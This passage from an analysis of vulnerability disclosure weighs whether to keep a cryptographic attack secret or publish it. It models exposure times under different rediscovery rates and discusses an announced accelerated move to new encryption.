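Even at 75 percent, secrecy cuts the average exposure from 12 months to 5.5 if defenders work as fast as they would after publication. If secrecy slows them so much that they need 24 months, the average exposure rises to 15.9 months and publication would have been better. At this rate, the two options break even when defenders need about 20 months. At the two lower rates, secrecy is still worthwhile even if it doubles the time they need.

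These figures assume that attackers do equal harm in every month of exposure, and that one rediscovery is as bad as publication. The second assumption understates the benefit of secrecy, because one rediscoverer is usually less dangerous than all the world's attackers. If no defence is possible, secrecy can only delay the harm. With a 75 percent yearly chance of rediscovery, the delay would average about nine months. That may still be worthwhile, but it prevents far less harm than a defence that arrives in time.

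A laboratory will rarely know which row of the table it is in. Suppose it thinks that yearly rediscovery rates of 2.5 and 75 percent are equally likely. The chance that the secret lasts a year is then the average of 97.5 and 25 percent, or about 61 percent. If the year passes without a rediscovery, the probability of the lower rate rises to about 80 percent, and the chance of surviving a second year is 83 percent. But the laboratory can only learn this way if it would notice a rediscovery, and a hostile finder would try to hide it.

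Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they were moving up the switch to new encryption on their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably need longer. New encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, and Castro cites an NSA warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now. For those messages, keeping the attack secret remains useful after the upgrade, until their contents no longer matter.
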